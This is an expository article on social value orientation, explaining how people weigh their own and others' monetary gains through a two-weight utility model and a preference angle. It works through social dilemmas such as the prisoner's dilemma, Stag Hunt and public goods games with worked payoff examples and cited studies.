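# Social value orientation: modelling how people weigh their own and others' gains in social dilemmas

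## Social dilemmas and why choices in them do not reveal motives

Social value orientation (SVO) is a person's preference about how to divide outcomes, usually money, between themselves and someone else. Social psychologists model it with two weights, one on the person's own gain and one on the other's, and usually report the pair as a single angle. Someone who puts no weight on the other's gain cares only about their own, while someone who weights the two equally would give up a dollar whenever that brought the other more than a dollar. *Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011) lists other names for the same idea across the social sciences, including social preferences, other-regarding preferences and welfare tradeoff ratios.

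Social value orientation grew out of laboratory research on cooperation. From the 1950s onwards, psychologists had people play simple games for points or small sums of money, and wanted to know why some players cooperated and others refused. The way the games worked made them poor tools for answering that question.

### The structure of a social dilemma

*Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980) defines a social dilemma as a situation in which each person receives more for defecting (not cooperating) than for cooperating, whatever the others do, but everyone receives less if all defect than if all cooperate. One of Dawes's examples is a pollution alert in Eugene, Oregon, when residents are asked to leave their cars at home. One more car makes no noticeable difference to the air, and a cyclist breathes the drivers' exhaust anyway, so each resident is better off driving. Yet they are all worse off when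 everyone drives than they would be if everyone cycled.

The smallest social dilemma, the prisoner's dilemma, has two players with two moves each. It is named after a story about two suspects whom a district attorney separates and invites to confess. Each player cooperates or defects without knowing the other's choice. The four possible payoffs are conventionally labelled T (temptation), R (reward), P (punishment) and S (sucker). They can be any numbers with T > R > P > S, and here they are 5, 3, 1 and 0.

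| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | R: you get 3, the other gets 3 | S: you get 0, the other gets 5 |
| **You defect** | T: you get 5, the other gets 0 | P: you get 1, the other gets 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting yields 5 and cooperating yields 3. If the other player defects, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. Defection is better either way, so a player who cares only about their own payoff doesn't need to guess what the other will do. Game theorists call such a move dominant. But the other player faces the same payoffs, and if both defect, they get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Neither can do better by switching to cooperation alone, since that player's payoff would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual defection is therefore an equilibrium, and Dawes calls such an equilibrium deficient because both players would prefer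 a different outcome.

The linear public goods game extends this to larger groups. Each of N members holds some tokens. A token kept is worth 1 to its owner; a token given to the common pot returns m to every member, the giver included. A member who starts with E tokens and gives g of them receives

E − g + mG,

where G is the number of tokens that all the members give between them. Giving one more token changes the giver's own payoff by m − 1 and the group's total by Nm − 1. The game is a social dilemma when the first of these is negative and the second positive, that is, when m lies between 1/N and 1.

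In *Explaining Cooperative Behavior in Public Goods Games*, Ackermann and Murphy (2019) gave each member of a four-person group 20 tokens and set m = 0.4. For each token a member gives, that member loses 0.6 and each of the other three gains 0.4. If everybody keeps everything, each member finishes with 20, and if everybody gives everything, each finishes with 32. A member who keeps everything while the other three give everything finishes with 44, and the others with 24 each. A member who gives everything while the others keep everything finishes with 8. Whatever the others do, a member finishes with 12 more by keeping everything than by giving everything.

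Some psychologists use the term more broadly. Van Lange, Joireman and colleagues (2013), in *The psychology of social dilemmas*, also include situations in which defection is tempting only some of the time. One example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each does best to swerve if the other will not. Cooperation is harder to explain under Dawes's narrower definition, because a purely self-interested player has no reason to cooperate, whatever they believe about the others.

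### One move, several motives

People cooperate even when they would earn more by defecting. Dawes describes a 1977 experiment, run with McTavish and Shaklee, in which groups of eight played once for what was then a substantial amount of money. Each player earned $8 more by defecting, whatever the others did, but everyone earned $2.50 if all cooperated and nothing if all defected. Although talking did not change the payoffs, 72% of players cooperated in groups that could talk beforehand, compared with 31% in groups that could not.

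Players with different motives can make the same choice, so a single choice does not show whether a player is generous or selfish. Take someone who defects in the prisoner's dilemma above. Greed is the obvious explanation, since defecting against a cooperator earns 5 rather than 3. But the player may have been willing to settle for 3 each and defected out of fear of exploitation, expecting the other to defect and preferring 1 to nothing. Or the player may have wanted to come out ahead. Defecting puts them 5 points ahead of a cooperator and level with a defector, whereas a cooperator can never do better than a tie.

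Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues (2021), in *Economic Games*, distinguish six motives that can guide play. Five of them, applied to the same payoffs, give these choices:

| What the player wants | If they expect cooperation | If they expect defection |
|---|---|---|
| The most for themselves | Defect (5 rather than 3) | Defect (1 rather than 0) |
| The largest lead over the other | Defect (ahead by 5 rather than level) | Defect (level rather than behind by 5) |
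| The largest joint gain | Cooperate (6 rather than 5) | Cooperate (5 rather than 2) |
| The most for the other | Cooperate (3 rather than 0) | Cooperate (5 rather than 1) |
| The smallest difference | Cooperate (0 rather than 5) | Defect (0 rather than 5) |

An observer who sees only a player's choice cannot infer the motive behind it. A player who wants the most for themselves and a player who wants to finish ahead of the other will both defect every time. A player who wants equal outcomes will cooperate if they expect the other person to cooperate and defect if they expect defection, so their choice can change even though their motive has not.

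Ackermann and Murphy point out that beliefs can matter even to a player who wants the largest joint gain. If T rises from 5 to 7 and the other payoffs stay the same, both of Dawes's conditions still hold. But a player who cares only about the joint total would now defect when expecting cooperation (for a total of 7 instead of 6) and cooperate when expecting defection (7 instead of 2).

Asking players what they expect the other player to do is a partial remedy. Keiffer and Deutsch, in *The Effects of Strategy and Reward Structure on the Development of Cooperation*, did this on every round of several repeated prisoner's dilemmas in the 1960s. They counted defection as exploitation when the player expected cooperation and as defence when the player expected defection. The players believed they were facing other people, but for most of the session they faced fixed programmes. In five of the six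 games, they exploited most when the programme always cooperated and least when it copied their own previous move. Each combination of game and programme had only six players. The method separates fear from other motives, but it does not distinguish greed from the wish to win.

Repeated play also makes motives harder to infer, because even a thoroughly selfish player has good reason to cooperate with an opponent who copies their moves, in order to receive cooperation next time. Motives cannot be inferred from the instructions either. Nearly all the early experiments told people to maximise their own gain, but Dawes suspected that many were trying to beat the other player anyway, or just to relieve the boredom. Van Lange, De Cremer and colleagues (2007), in *Self-Interest and Beyond*, observe that nobody ever sees a motive directly; people see only two or more persons reacting to each other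 and producing good or bad outcomes.

### Taking away the other player's move

In 1968 David Messick and Charles McClintock proposed a way round the problem in *Motivational Bases of Choice in Experimental Games*. They removed the other player's move. In a decomposed game one person chooses among divisions of money between themselves and another person, and the other person simply receives the result. (Economists would call it a kind of dictator game.) For example:

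- $100 for me and $10 for you, or
- $85 for each of us.

Someone who picks the second option gives up $15 so that the other person will have $75 more. Because the other person has no decision to make, someone who picks the second option cannot be expecting cooperation in return, and someone who picks the first cannot be acting out of fear of exploitation. If the choice happens once and the two remain strangers, neither option can be a strategy for future dealings. The choice then reflects, at least mainly, a preference between the two divisions of money.

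A single choice of this kind is consistent with several motives. Someone who chooses $100 for themselves and $10 for the other person over $85 each may want more money or a bigger lead ($90 against none). The $85 option may instead appeal to someone who wants a larger total ($170 against $110), equality, or more for the other person. Separating these motives requires further choices in which they favour different options. If the options are $85 each or $80 for the chooser and $10 for the other person, only someone willing to give up $5 to be ahead would choose the second. Measuring tasks combine several such choices.

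Using real money also helps, because people who want to look more generous than they are have to pay to do so. But it creates a practical problem, because two people who each divide money with the other are playing a game again. Ackermann and Murphy avoided this by arranging people in a ring, so that each person gave to one neighbour and received from the other.

This problem matters because "decomposed game" also has an older meaning that is still in use. In 1965 Dean Pruitt presented the prisoner's dilemma to players as a choice between two divisions of payoffs instead of a table. Both players chose, and each received the sum of what the two choices gave them. Keiffer and Deutsch used the term in this sense, and Kuper-Smith and Korn (2023), in *Linearly-additive decomposed 2 × 2 games*, still recommend such games as a way to vary the framing. But the players still face the same dilemma.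 Greiff, Ackermann and Murphy (2018), in *Playing a Game or Making a Decision?*, work through a case in which each player can choose either $100 for self and $50 for the other, or $85 for both. If both choose the equal split, each gets $170. If both choose the other option, each gets $150. If they choose differently, the one who took the $100 gets $185 and the other gets $135. This is a prisoner's dilemma with T = 185, R = 170, P = 150 and S = 135.

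Greiff and colleagues then tested how much the other player's move matters. They had 192 people face the same six sets of divisions in four forms, including a one-sided choice with fixed roles and a full game shown as a table of joint payoffs, and scored each person's concern for the other in each form. Average scores hardly differed between the forms, but a person's score in the one-sided choice correlated at only 0.26 with their score in the table game. Measurement noise can hardly account for a correlation that low. Murphy and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.915 when people repeated a longer version of the one-sided task, and even the lower retest correlations that Greiff and colleagues cite are 0.79. Some people became much more generous once the other person could act and others much less, so the group averages hid these changes.

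### Four orientations, and the assumption that stays

Four orientations recur in this research, and the choice between $100 for oneself with $10 for the other person and $85 each illustrates them. A prosocial person wants high or equal outcomes for both people and chooses $85 each. An individualist wants the most for themselves and takes the $100 regardless of what the other person receives. A competitor also takes the $100, but does so to get $90 more than the other person. An altruist mainly wants the other person to gain, and chooses $85 each because that person then gets $85 instead of $10. Researchers often group individualists and competitors together as proself.

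All this departs from the postulate of narrow self-interest, which holds that people maximise their own payoff and are indifferent to everyone else's. Murphy and Ackermann, in *Social Value Orientation*, grant that this postulate is precise and powerful but consider it often wrong. SVO still includes pure self-interest as one orientation, the individualist's, which gives the other person a weight of zero, so Murphy and colleagues regard SVO as an extension of rational choice theory, not a challenge to it. Game theory does not require selfishness either. As Thielmann and colleagues explain, a rational player can rank the possible outcomes, ties allowed, and acts on that ranking. The ranking can give any weight to the player's own and others' money.

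SVO still requires preferences to be consistent. A person may prefer $85 each to $100 for themselves and $10 for the other, and may prefer that split to $50 and $60, but must then prefer $85 each to $50 and $60. This property is called transitivity, and most people's choices satisfy it. In Ackermann and Murphy's experiment, four of the 128 participants gave intransitive answers. Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma therefore need not be a mistake, since a consistent person may prefer 3 for each player to 5 for themselves and nothing for the other. Dawes concluded that a game whose money payoffs form a social dilemma may not be a dilemma for the people playing it, given what they want.

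## One angle for the weights on own and others' gains

A consistent person can rank divisions of money in endless ways, so a theory of orientation needs a rule that produces the ranking. In *Toward a Model of Interpersonal Motivation in Experimental Games*, Griesinger and Livingston (1973) proposed that each person gives one weight to their own outcome and another to the other person's. The rule has a single adjustable number, the relative size of the two weights, which determines every choice in a decomposed game. Earlier researchers had defined own gain, joint gain and the size of one's lead over the other person as separate motives. In this model, each motive corresponds to a particular value of that number, and people can also have values in between.

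### Two weights and a direction

A person's own outcome, x, runs along the horizontal axis of a plane and the other person's outcome, y, up the vertical axis, so every division of money is a point. For example, $100 for oneself and $10 for the other is the point (100, 10), and $85 each is (85, 85). The utility of a point, meaning how much the person likes it, is

U = a·x + b·y,

where a is the weight on one's own outcome and b the weight on the other's. Of any two points, the person chooses the one with the higher utility.

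Doubling both weights doubles every utility but leaves the ranking as it was, so only their relative size affects choices. For anyone who would rather have more money than less, a is positive, and dividing by it gives

U = x + w·y, with w = b/a.

The weight ratio w is the most, in dollars, that a person will give up so that the other gains a dollar. A person with w = 0.5 will give up at most 50 cents, and a person with w = 0 will give up nothing. A person with a negative w will pay to make the other lose money.

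The weight w can also be expressed as an angle. The preference angle is the angle between the horizontal axis and an arrow drawn from the origin to the point a units to the right and b units up. Its tangent is w. Panizza, Vostroknutov and Coricelli (2021), in *How conformity can lead to polarised social behaviour*, give the example of a person at 30 degrees, for whom a point to the other is worth about 0.58 of a point to themselves. The angle is not proportional to w, since doubling the angle to 60 degrees triples w to about 1.73.

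Utility rises fastest in the direction of the arrow. It stays the same along any line at right angles to the arrow, called an indifference line because the person likes all the points on it equally. An individualist's indifference lines are vertical, since moving up or down changes only the other person's outcome. For someone who weighs both outcomes equally, the lines slope down from left to right at 45 degrees, because moving a dollar from one person to the other leaves the total unchanged.

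| Orientation | Preference angle | w | Utility | Indifference lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 90° | no finite value | y | Horizontal |
| Equal concern | 45° | 1 | x + y | Falling, one for one |
| Individualist | 0° | 0 | x | Vertical |
| Competitor | −45° | −1 | x − y | Rising, one for one |

In *Social Propensities*, MacCoun and Polcz (2017) prefer the older names MaxOther, MaxJoint, MaxOwn and MaxRel (for relative gain), which describe what a person maximises. They point out that giving equal weight to both outcomes is only one of many ways to be prosocial.

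The four names mark four directions, but a person can lie anywhere between them. At 20 degrees, w is 0.36, so a person would give up $1 to bring the other $3 but not to bring them $2. At negative angles, a full competitor would pay $1 to make the other lose more than $1, while someone at −10 degrees would pay $1 only if the other lost more than $5.67. Murphy and colleagues therefore treat social value orientation as a quantity, the amount a person will sacrifice to make someone else better or worse off.

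The arrow can also point into the rest of the plane. A person at −90 degrees, whom MacCoun and Polcz label sadistic, cares only about reducing the other's outcome. Three other orientations put a negative weight on one's own outcome: the martyr (135 degrees) wants to lose while the other gains, the masochist (180 degrees) simply wants to lose, and the sadomasochist (−135 degrees) wants both people to lose. A sadomasochist with weights of −1 and −1 has a weight ratio of w = 1, the same as a person with equal concern, although their preferences are opposite. Finding the angle therefore requires the signs of both weights as well as their ratio.

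These orientations matter little in practice. Kerschbamer (2015), in *The geometry of distributional preferences and a non-parametric identification approach*, assumes that everyone prefers more money for themselves when the other person's amount stays fixed. He notes that experimenters essentially never see people destroy their own money because they have more than someone else.

### Where a choice turns

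The choice between (100, 10) and (85, 85) shows how the model turns a decision into information about w. The two options are equally good when

100 + 10w = 85 + 85w,

which gives 15 = 75w, or w = 0.2. The corresponding preference angle is about 11 degrees. Anyone with a higher w takes $85 each, and anyone with a lower w takes the $100.

It therefore takes only modest concern for the other person to choose the equal split: valuing the other's dollar at 21 cents is enough.

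On the plane, the line through the two options falls by 75 for every 15 it moves to the right. A person at 11 degrees has indifference lines with this slope and so values the two options equally. Altruists and people with equal concern prefer the option that gives the other person more, while individualists and competitors prefer the one that gives themselves more. Griesinger and Livingston used this geometry to interpret the dominance classes of decomposed games, which group the games by the motives that favour each option.

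The second choice, which separates individualists from competitors, is between $85 each and $80 for oneself with $10 for the other. A person is indifferent between these options at w = −1/15, or an angle of about −4 degrees. If the model holds, someone who takes the $100 in the first choice and the $85 in the second must have an angle between −4 and 11 degrees.

More questions narrow the range further. *Why Motive Matters* (2025), a paper on how people judge criminals' aims, describes a series of choices between $10 for a friend and $5, then $10, then $15 for the chooser. The turning points are w = 0.5, 1 and 1.5, so someone who passes up $10 but keeps $15 has a w between 1 and 1.5. Qi, Vul and Powell (2025), in *An accurate and efficient measure of welfare tradeoff ratios*, calculate that over a range from −2 to 3, nine such choices place w within 0.5 of its true value, and 49 place it within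 0.1.

### Why the options should lie on a circle

A single choice can reveal much more if the person picks from a whole curve of options. Suppose the options form a circle of radius 50 around the point (50, 50). The option at angle φ, measured from the centre, gives

x = 50 + 50 cos φ and y = 50 + 50 sin φ.

Now take a person with preference angle θ, and scale their weights so that a = cos θ and b = sin θ. Apart from a constant, the utility of the option at φ is

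50(cos θ cos φ + sin θ sin φ) = 50 cos(φ − θ).

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero, so the person's favourite option on the circle is the one at φ = θ, their preference angle. Moving the whole circle adds the same amount to every option's utility, so the position of its centre makes no difference in the model. Centring the circle at (50, 50) keeps every amount at or above zero.

The result depends on how the rate of exchange changes along the circle. Starting from (100, 50), the individualist's favourite, the first dollar given up brings the other person almost $10. Each further dollar brings less, and around (85, 85) it brings only about $1. A person with w = 0.2 will give up a dollar as long as the other person gains at least $5 from it, so they stop at about (99, 60), where the rate has dropped to $5 per dollar.

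Along the straight line from (100, 50) to (50, 100), each dollar given up brings the other person one dollar. Because the rate is constant on a straight line, a person with w below 1 gives up nothing and stays at (100, 50), while a person with w above 1 goes all the way to (50, 100). A person with w = 1 is indifferent between all points on the line.

| Preference angle | w | Best point on the circle | Best point on the line |
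|---|---|---|---|
| −45° | −1 | (85, 15) | (100, 50) |
| 0° | 0 | (100, 50) | (100, 50) |
| 11° | 0.2 | (99, 60) | (100, 50) |
| 30° | 0.58 | (93, 75) | (100, 50) |
| 45° | 1 | (85, 85) | Any point |
| 60° | 1.73 | (75, 93) | (50, 100) |
| 90° | no finite value | (50, 100) | (50, 100) |

A person with linear utility who chooses from a straight line of options is in effect choosing between its two ends, however many points lie between them. Qi and colleagues criticise measures built from straight lines for this reason. Such measures can still sort people by using several lines of different slopes, each with its own turning point.

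Panizza and colleagues had 376 people choose repeatedly between (100, 50) and another point, nearly always one close to a circle of radius 50 around (50, 50). On the circle itself, a person should be indifferent between (100, 50) and the point at twice their own preference angle. Someone at 30 degrees should therefore accept generous alternatives up to 60 degrees, where they give up 25 points and the other person gains about 43, again a ratio of 0.58.

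Part of the reason for using a circle was that most models of social preferences make the same predictions for options on it, so a model with one number was enough. For the same reason, choices from the circle can do little to show whether the one-number model is better than the others.

Other curves work too. Qi and colleagues show that each option is best for some value of w if the options lie on a curve that bulges outwards throughout. They built a task, the Lambda Slider, on a parabola. In one version a slider position s, anywhere from −2 to 2, gives

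x = 70 − 11.25s² and y = 50 + 22.5s.

The utility x + w·y is highest at s = w, so the position a person chooses equals their weight ratio. Someone with w = 0 chooses (70, 50), and someone with w = 1 chooses (58.75, 72.5).

A person could also use such a slider without weighing the amounts, by treating one end as "mean" and the other as "nice" and picking a spot in between. Qi and colleagues tested this with three sliders whose ranges differed, so that the same spot stood for a different w on each. People would pick the same spot every time if they were choosing a degree of niceness, but not if they were choosing a rate of exchange. Among the 16 people who passed the attention checks, the spot shifted, and the data strongly favoured the rate-of-exchange explanation, though the sample was small and the money hypothetical. Many answers also clustered where both people received the same amount,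 a point the two-weight formula does not treat as special.

### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that a person trades off their own money against the other's at the same rate everywhere on the plane. Someone who prefers $85 each to $100 for themselves and $10 for the other must also prefer $85,000 each to $100,000 and $10,000. Economists would usually expect the rate to vary. *Altruism by age and social proximity*, which reports surveys on giving up health and wealth for others, gives the standard reasoning that an extra unit of something adds less when a person already has more of it, and that giving becomes more worthwhile when the other person has less. Indifference lines would then be curves. A short stretch of a curve is close to a straight line, so the formula might work well for sums of a few dollars and badly for a year's salary.

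The angle also takes no account of equality. A person at 45 degrees is indifferent between both people getting $85 and one getting $170 while the other gets nothing. Kerschbamer's own method drops the straight lines and lets a person's attitude to the other depend on which of them has more.

The plane represents only one other person's gains. In a group, the formula also needs a rule for whether each member gets the same weight, and a weight measured towards one person may not apply to another. Qi and colleagues asked people to divide hypothetical money with ten people they knew, from family and friends to adversaries. Among the 30 participants who passed the attention checks, the average w was 0.86 (about 41°) towards the person they felt closest to and −0.86 (about −41°) towards the most distant. A single angle can therefore describe someone's attitude to strangers or to one particular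 person, but hardly to people in general.

Finally, the two outcomes must be in comparable units. MacCoun and Polcz require a common scale, such as points, cookies or dollars. Recording one's own outcome in dollars and the other's in cents would reduce the angle for equal concern from 45 degrees to 0.6 without any change in preferences. The same problem arises when a dollar adds more to one person's welfare than to the other's. A rich person who cares equally about their own welfare and a poor person's might value the poor person's dollar well above their own, which would put their w in money above 1. Qi and colleagues assume that money translates into welfare at the same constant rate for both people, and acknowledge that this may not be exactly true.

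### What the angle discards

The angle gives the arrow's direction but not its length. A person with weights of 1 and 1 and a person with weights of 10 and 10 are both at 45 degrees, although the second cares ten times as much about both outcomes. If people always chose the option with the higher utility, we could not tell these two apart from any set of choices between divisions of money. *Mapping Power Relations* (De Luca, 2025) similarly discards length by representing a player's altruistic, selfish or antagonistic stance as a normalised vector, in games with three players as well as two.

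Real choices are noisier, and strength may then affect how consistent they are. Someone who cares a lot should pick the better option more reliably than someone who cares little. MacCoun and Polcz model this unreliability with a parameter they call clarity. The probability that a person endorses a division rises with its value to them, gradually when clarity is low and in a near jump from zero to one when clarity is high. The Ring Measure, a task built on the circle, yields both an angle and a length, and the length indicates how consistently a person chose. But a person may also choose inconsistently because they misunderstood the task or stopped paying attention, so a short length is weak evidence that they care little about money.

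### The same ratio under other names

Economists often write utility as one's own payoff plus a coefficient, equal to w, times the other person's payoff, and call the coefficient an altruism parameter. Their more general term is the marginal rate of substitution, which here is the rate at which a person would give up their own money for a small increase in the other's. In the two-weight formula this rate equals w at every point. In other models it can vary, and not only with the amounts involved. Cox, Friedman and Gjerstad (2004), in *A Tractable Model of Reciprocity and Fairness*, let it depend on a person's emotional state, which depends partly on how kindly the other person has behaved.

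The names of the types differ as well. Kerschbamer calls people altruistic if their well-being always rises with the other's payoff. That includes everyone with a positive w, even someone at 5 degrees, whereas the altruist at 90 degrees gives no weight to their own outcome. Economists variously describe people with a negative w as spiteful, competitive or status-seeking.

The closest concept in psychology is the welfare trade-off ratio, the amount of their own welfare a person would give up to change someone else's by a given amount. Qi and colleagues write it as λ, in a formula identical to x + w·y, and consider it fundamentally the same as social value orientation. They see the difference as mostly historical. Researchers on social value orientation traditionally sorted people into categories and looked for a stable disposition towards an unidentified other, while those who study welfare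 trade-off ratios usually treat the ratio as continuous and specific to each decision. A ratio of 0.5 towards a sister and a preference angle of 27 degrees towards a stranger express the same rate of exchange, but neither reliably predicts how the person would treat the other recipient.

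## How an orientation changes a social dilemma

The weight ratio alone determines a player's choice in a decomposed game, but in a social dilemma what each player gets also depends on the other's move, so a prediction has to start from the whole table of outcomes. In 1978, the social psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut used interdependence theory to explain how players get from this table to a choice. The given matrix shows what each player gets before either considers the other. Each player then turns it into an effective matrix, which shows what every outcome is worth to them once they also count the other's gains and losses, and chooses based on that.

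In *Self-Interest and Beyond*, Van Lange and colleagues describe two partners who want to go to the cinema together but prefer different films. Their tastes in films make up the given matrix. Whether one of them gives in depends on the effective matrix, which may also include the value they place on their partner's enjoyment. People may move from the given matrix to the effective one after careful thought or with virtually none, so the theory doesn't require them to calculate consciously.

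Interdependence theory allows several transformations, including one that favours equal outcomes. The two-weight model uses only one kind: a player's transformed payoff is their own payoff plus w times the other's. In the prisoner's dilemma, your transformed payoffs are:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | R + wR | S + wT |
| **You defect** | T + wS | P + wP |

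At w = 0 this is the given matrix. The transformed payoffs show how one person ranks the outcomes, so higher payoffs for two people who care about each other do not mean that they receive more money.

### When cooperating pays

Suppose the other player cooperates. Cooperating is then worth R + wR to you and defecting is worth T + wS, so cooperating is better when

w > (T − R)/(R − S).

If the other player defects, cooperating is worth S + wT and defecting is worth P + wP, so cooperating is better when

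w > (P − S)/(T − P).

Each fraction is what you give up by cooperating divided by what the other player gains from it. In the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, if you cooperate with a cooperator, you lose 2 (3 instead of 5) and the other player gains 3 (3 instead of 0), so the threshold is 2/3, or an angle of about 34 degrees. If you cooperate with a defector, you lose 1 and the other player gains 4, so the threshold is 1/4, or about 14 degrees.

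The thresholds depend only on the ratios of differences between payoffs, so they stay the same if we add $10 to every payoff or multiply every payoff by a thousand.

Computer scientists have arrived at the threshold against a cooperator in another way. In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) add α times everyone's total payoff to each player's own payoff. They define the game's selfishness level as the smallest α at which some equilibrium also gives the highest total. Since the total includes the player's own payoff, the player's own money has a weight of 1 + α and everyone else's a weight of α, so w = α/(1 + α). The selfishness level of the game above is 2, which again gives w = 2/3. But this measure only establishes whether mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Mutual defection may be one as well, depending on the threshold against a defector.

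Which of the two thresholds is higher depends on whether defecting gains more against a cooperator or a defector. If A = T − R is the gain from defecting against a cooperator, B = P − S is the gain from defecting against a defector, and K = R − P, then the threshold is A/(K + B) against a cooperator and B/(K + A) against a defector. Cooperating with a cooperator therefore takes more concern than cooperating with a defector when A is larger than B, and less when B is larger.

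If A and B are equal, the thresholds coincide and the other player's move no longer matters. Greiff and colleagues built such a game from two divisions of money ($100 and $50, or $85 each), with payoffs of $185, $170, $150 and $135. Both thresholds are 15/35, or 0.43, which is also the weight ratio at which a person is indifferent between the two divisions. So according to the model, anyone who picks the equal split when the other person has no move should also cooperate in the game. Greiff and colleagues found only a weak correlation between choices in the two settings, which is evidence against a fixed w.

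### The same weight in two different games

Between the two thresholds, the transformed game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. What it becomes depends on which threshold is lower. Let both players have w = 0.5. With given payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the transformed matrix is as follows, with your payoff first in each cell:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 4.5, 4.5 | 2.5, 5 |
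| **You defect** | 5, 2.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |

This is a game of Chicken, in which T > R > S > P. Each player would still rather defect against a cooperator (5 instead of 4.5), but mutual defection is now the worst outcome for both. In two of the three equilibria, one player cooperates and the other defects. The cooperator would fall from 2.5 to 1.5 by defecting, and the defector would fall from 5 to 4.5 by cooperating. In the third, each player cooperates with probability 2/3 and can expect about 3.83 from either choice.

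Now change the given payoffs to 5, 4, 2 and 0. This is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the thresholds have changed places. Cooperating with a cooperator costs 1 and brings the other 4, so that threshold is 1/4. Cooperating with a defector costs 2 and brings the other 3, so that threshold is 2/3. At w = 0.5 the transformed matrix is:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 6, 6 | 2.5, 5 |
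| **You defect** | 5, 2.5 | 3, 3 |

This is a Stag Hunt, in which R > T > P > S. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Psychologists also call it the assurance or trust dilemma. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, because a player who switched to defection would get 5 instead of 6. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because a player who switched to cooperation would get 2.5 instead of 3. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each player cooperates with probability 1/3. Both players prefer mutual cooperation, but which equilibrium they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

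In both games, players with w below 1/4 face a prisoner's dilemma, and players with w above 2/3 do best to cooperate whatever the other does. The games differ for people in between, who in the model have angles from 14 to 34 degrees. In Chicken, they cooperate with a defector and defect against a cooperator. A player with w = 0.5, for example, will give up a dollar only if it brings the other at least two. Cooperating with a defector brings the other $4 for every $1 given up, while cooperating with a cooperator brings only $1.50. The two-weight formula does not include whether the other person deserves the money.

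The two games also differ when only one player cares about the other's gain, as when a player with w = 0.5 faces a purely self-interested player who always defects. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the player who cares still cooperates and gets nothing, while the other gets 5. Their joint gain is 5, rather than the 2 it would be if both defected. With payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0, the player who cares also defects, and each gets 2, as two self-interested players would.

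### What a negative weight does

The transformed gain from defecting is (T − R) − w(R − S) against a cooperator and (P − S) − w(T − P) against a defector. Both gains are positive at w = 0 and grow as w falls below zero. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, a self-interested player (w = 0) gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. For a full competitor (w = −1), both gains are 5.

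Competitors can create a conflict even where the payoffs contain hardly any. Suppose the given payoffs form a Stag Hunt, with R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. A self-interested player who expects cooperation cooperates, because 4 is more than 3. A player with the same expectation but w below −1/4 defects, giving up 1 so that the other loses 4. In *The psychology of social dilemmas*, Van Lange and colleagues count the Stag Hunt as a social dilemma partly because defecting is best for someone who cares more about beating the other player than about good outcomes for both.

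### Caring about payoffs or about satisfaction

The formula puts a weight on the other player's payoff. But if I care about your happiness, and your happiness depends partly on mine, perhaps the weight should go on your utility instead. In *Games with Synergistic Preferences*, Jamison (2011) defines each player's utility as a·(own payoff) + b·(the other's utility). Since the other's utility may in turn depend on the player's own, the two have to be solved together.

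Jamison compares three types of player. An "economist" cares only about their own payoff. A "socialist" gives a weight of 1/2 to their own payoff and 1/2 to the other's utility. A "Jones", who wants to keep ahead of the neighbours, uses weights of 1/3 and −2/3. They play a prisoner's dilemma with T = 3, R = 0, P = −6 and S = −9, in which both thresholds are w = 1/3. Economists and Joneses always defect. A socialist cooperates with an economist or another socialist, but is indifferent between cooperating and defecting against a Jones.

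Solving for the utilities in terms of money explains the pattern. The socialist acts like someone with w = 1 towards an economist, 0.5 towards another socialist and 1/3 towards a Jones. So, oddly, cooperating with a selfish opponent takes less altruism than cooperating with a kind one. Jamison's explanation is that defecting hurts the selfish opponent more, because a kind opponent takes some comfort in the defector's gain.

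For any two players with fixed weights, this version reduces to the two-weight model, with a different w for each pairing, so researchers cannot tell which version is right from choices between amounts of money. But if the weights do apply to utility, a person's w towards a stranger depends partly on what kind of person they think the stranger is. Jamison also uses the model to dispute the economist Julio Rotemberg's claim that people cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma only if both feel altruistic towards each other. One altruist is enough for one player to cooperate, though not for both.

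### Groups: the sum or the mean of the others' outcomes

With more than one other person, the formula has to say what w multiplies. It could be the sum of the others' outcomes or their mean. In a linear public goods game, giving one more token costs the giver 1 − m, because the pot returns m of it, and brings each of the other N − 1 members m. If w applies to the sum, giving pays when wm(N − 1) exceeds 1 − m, that is, when

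w > (1 − m)/(m(N − 1)).

If w applies to the mean, the others' average rises by only m, so giving pays when

w > (1 − m)/m.

In Ackermann and Murphy's game, with N = 4 and m = 0.4, the threshold for contributing is w = 0.5 (27 degrees) if w applies to the sum of the others' payoffs, and w = 1.5 (56 degrees) if it applies to their mean. Someone with w = 1, who weights one other person's money equally with their own, gives all 20 tokens if w applies to the sum and none if it applies to the mean.

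The gap is even larger in Garrett Hardin's story of the overgrazed common. In Dawes's numerical version, ten bulls on a common pasture each grow to 1,000 pounds, but eleven would each reach only 900. If ten herdsmen have one bull each, a herdsman who adds a second gains 800 pounds, and the other nine lose 100 pounds each. To hold back, he needs a w of 800/900, or 0.89, if the weight applies to the sum of the others' losses, and a w of 8 if it applies to the mean.

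In mathematical terms the choice is harmless. The mean's w is just N − 1 times the sum's. Apt and Schäfer prove the same kind of equivalence for four formulas from the literature on altruism in games, which all describe the same preferences once the numbers are converted. For the four-person game, the same threshold looks like this:

| What the player maximises | Weight at which giving starts to pay |
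|---|---|
| Own payoff + w × the sum of the others' | w = 0.5 |
| Own payoff + w × the mean of the others' | w = 1.5 |
| Own payoff + α × the group's total | α = 1 |
| (1 − β) × own payoff + β × the whole group's mean | β = 0.8 |
| (1 − δ) × own payoff + δ × the sum of the others' | δ = 1/3 |

The choice between the sum and the mean of others' gains matters when the weight on those gains comes from a separate task. Psychologists usually measure orientation with choices that affect one other person, where the sum and the mean are the same, so the task doesn't show which to use in a group of four. A researcher who finds that people at 35 degrees give generously could count this as a success for the sum and a failure for the mean without having learned which one people use.

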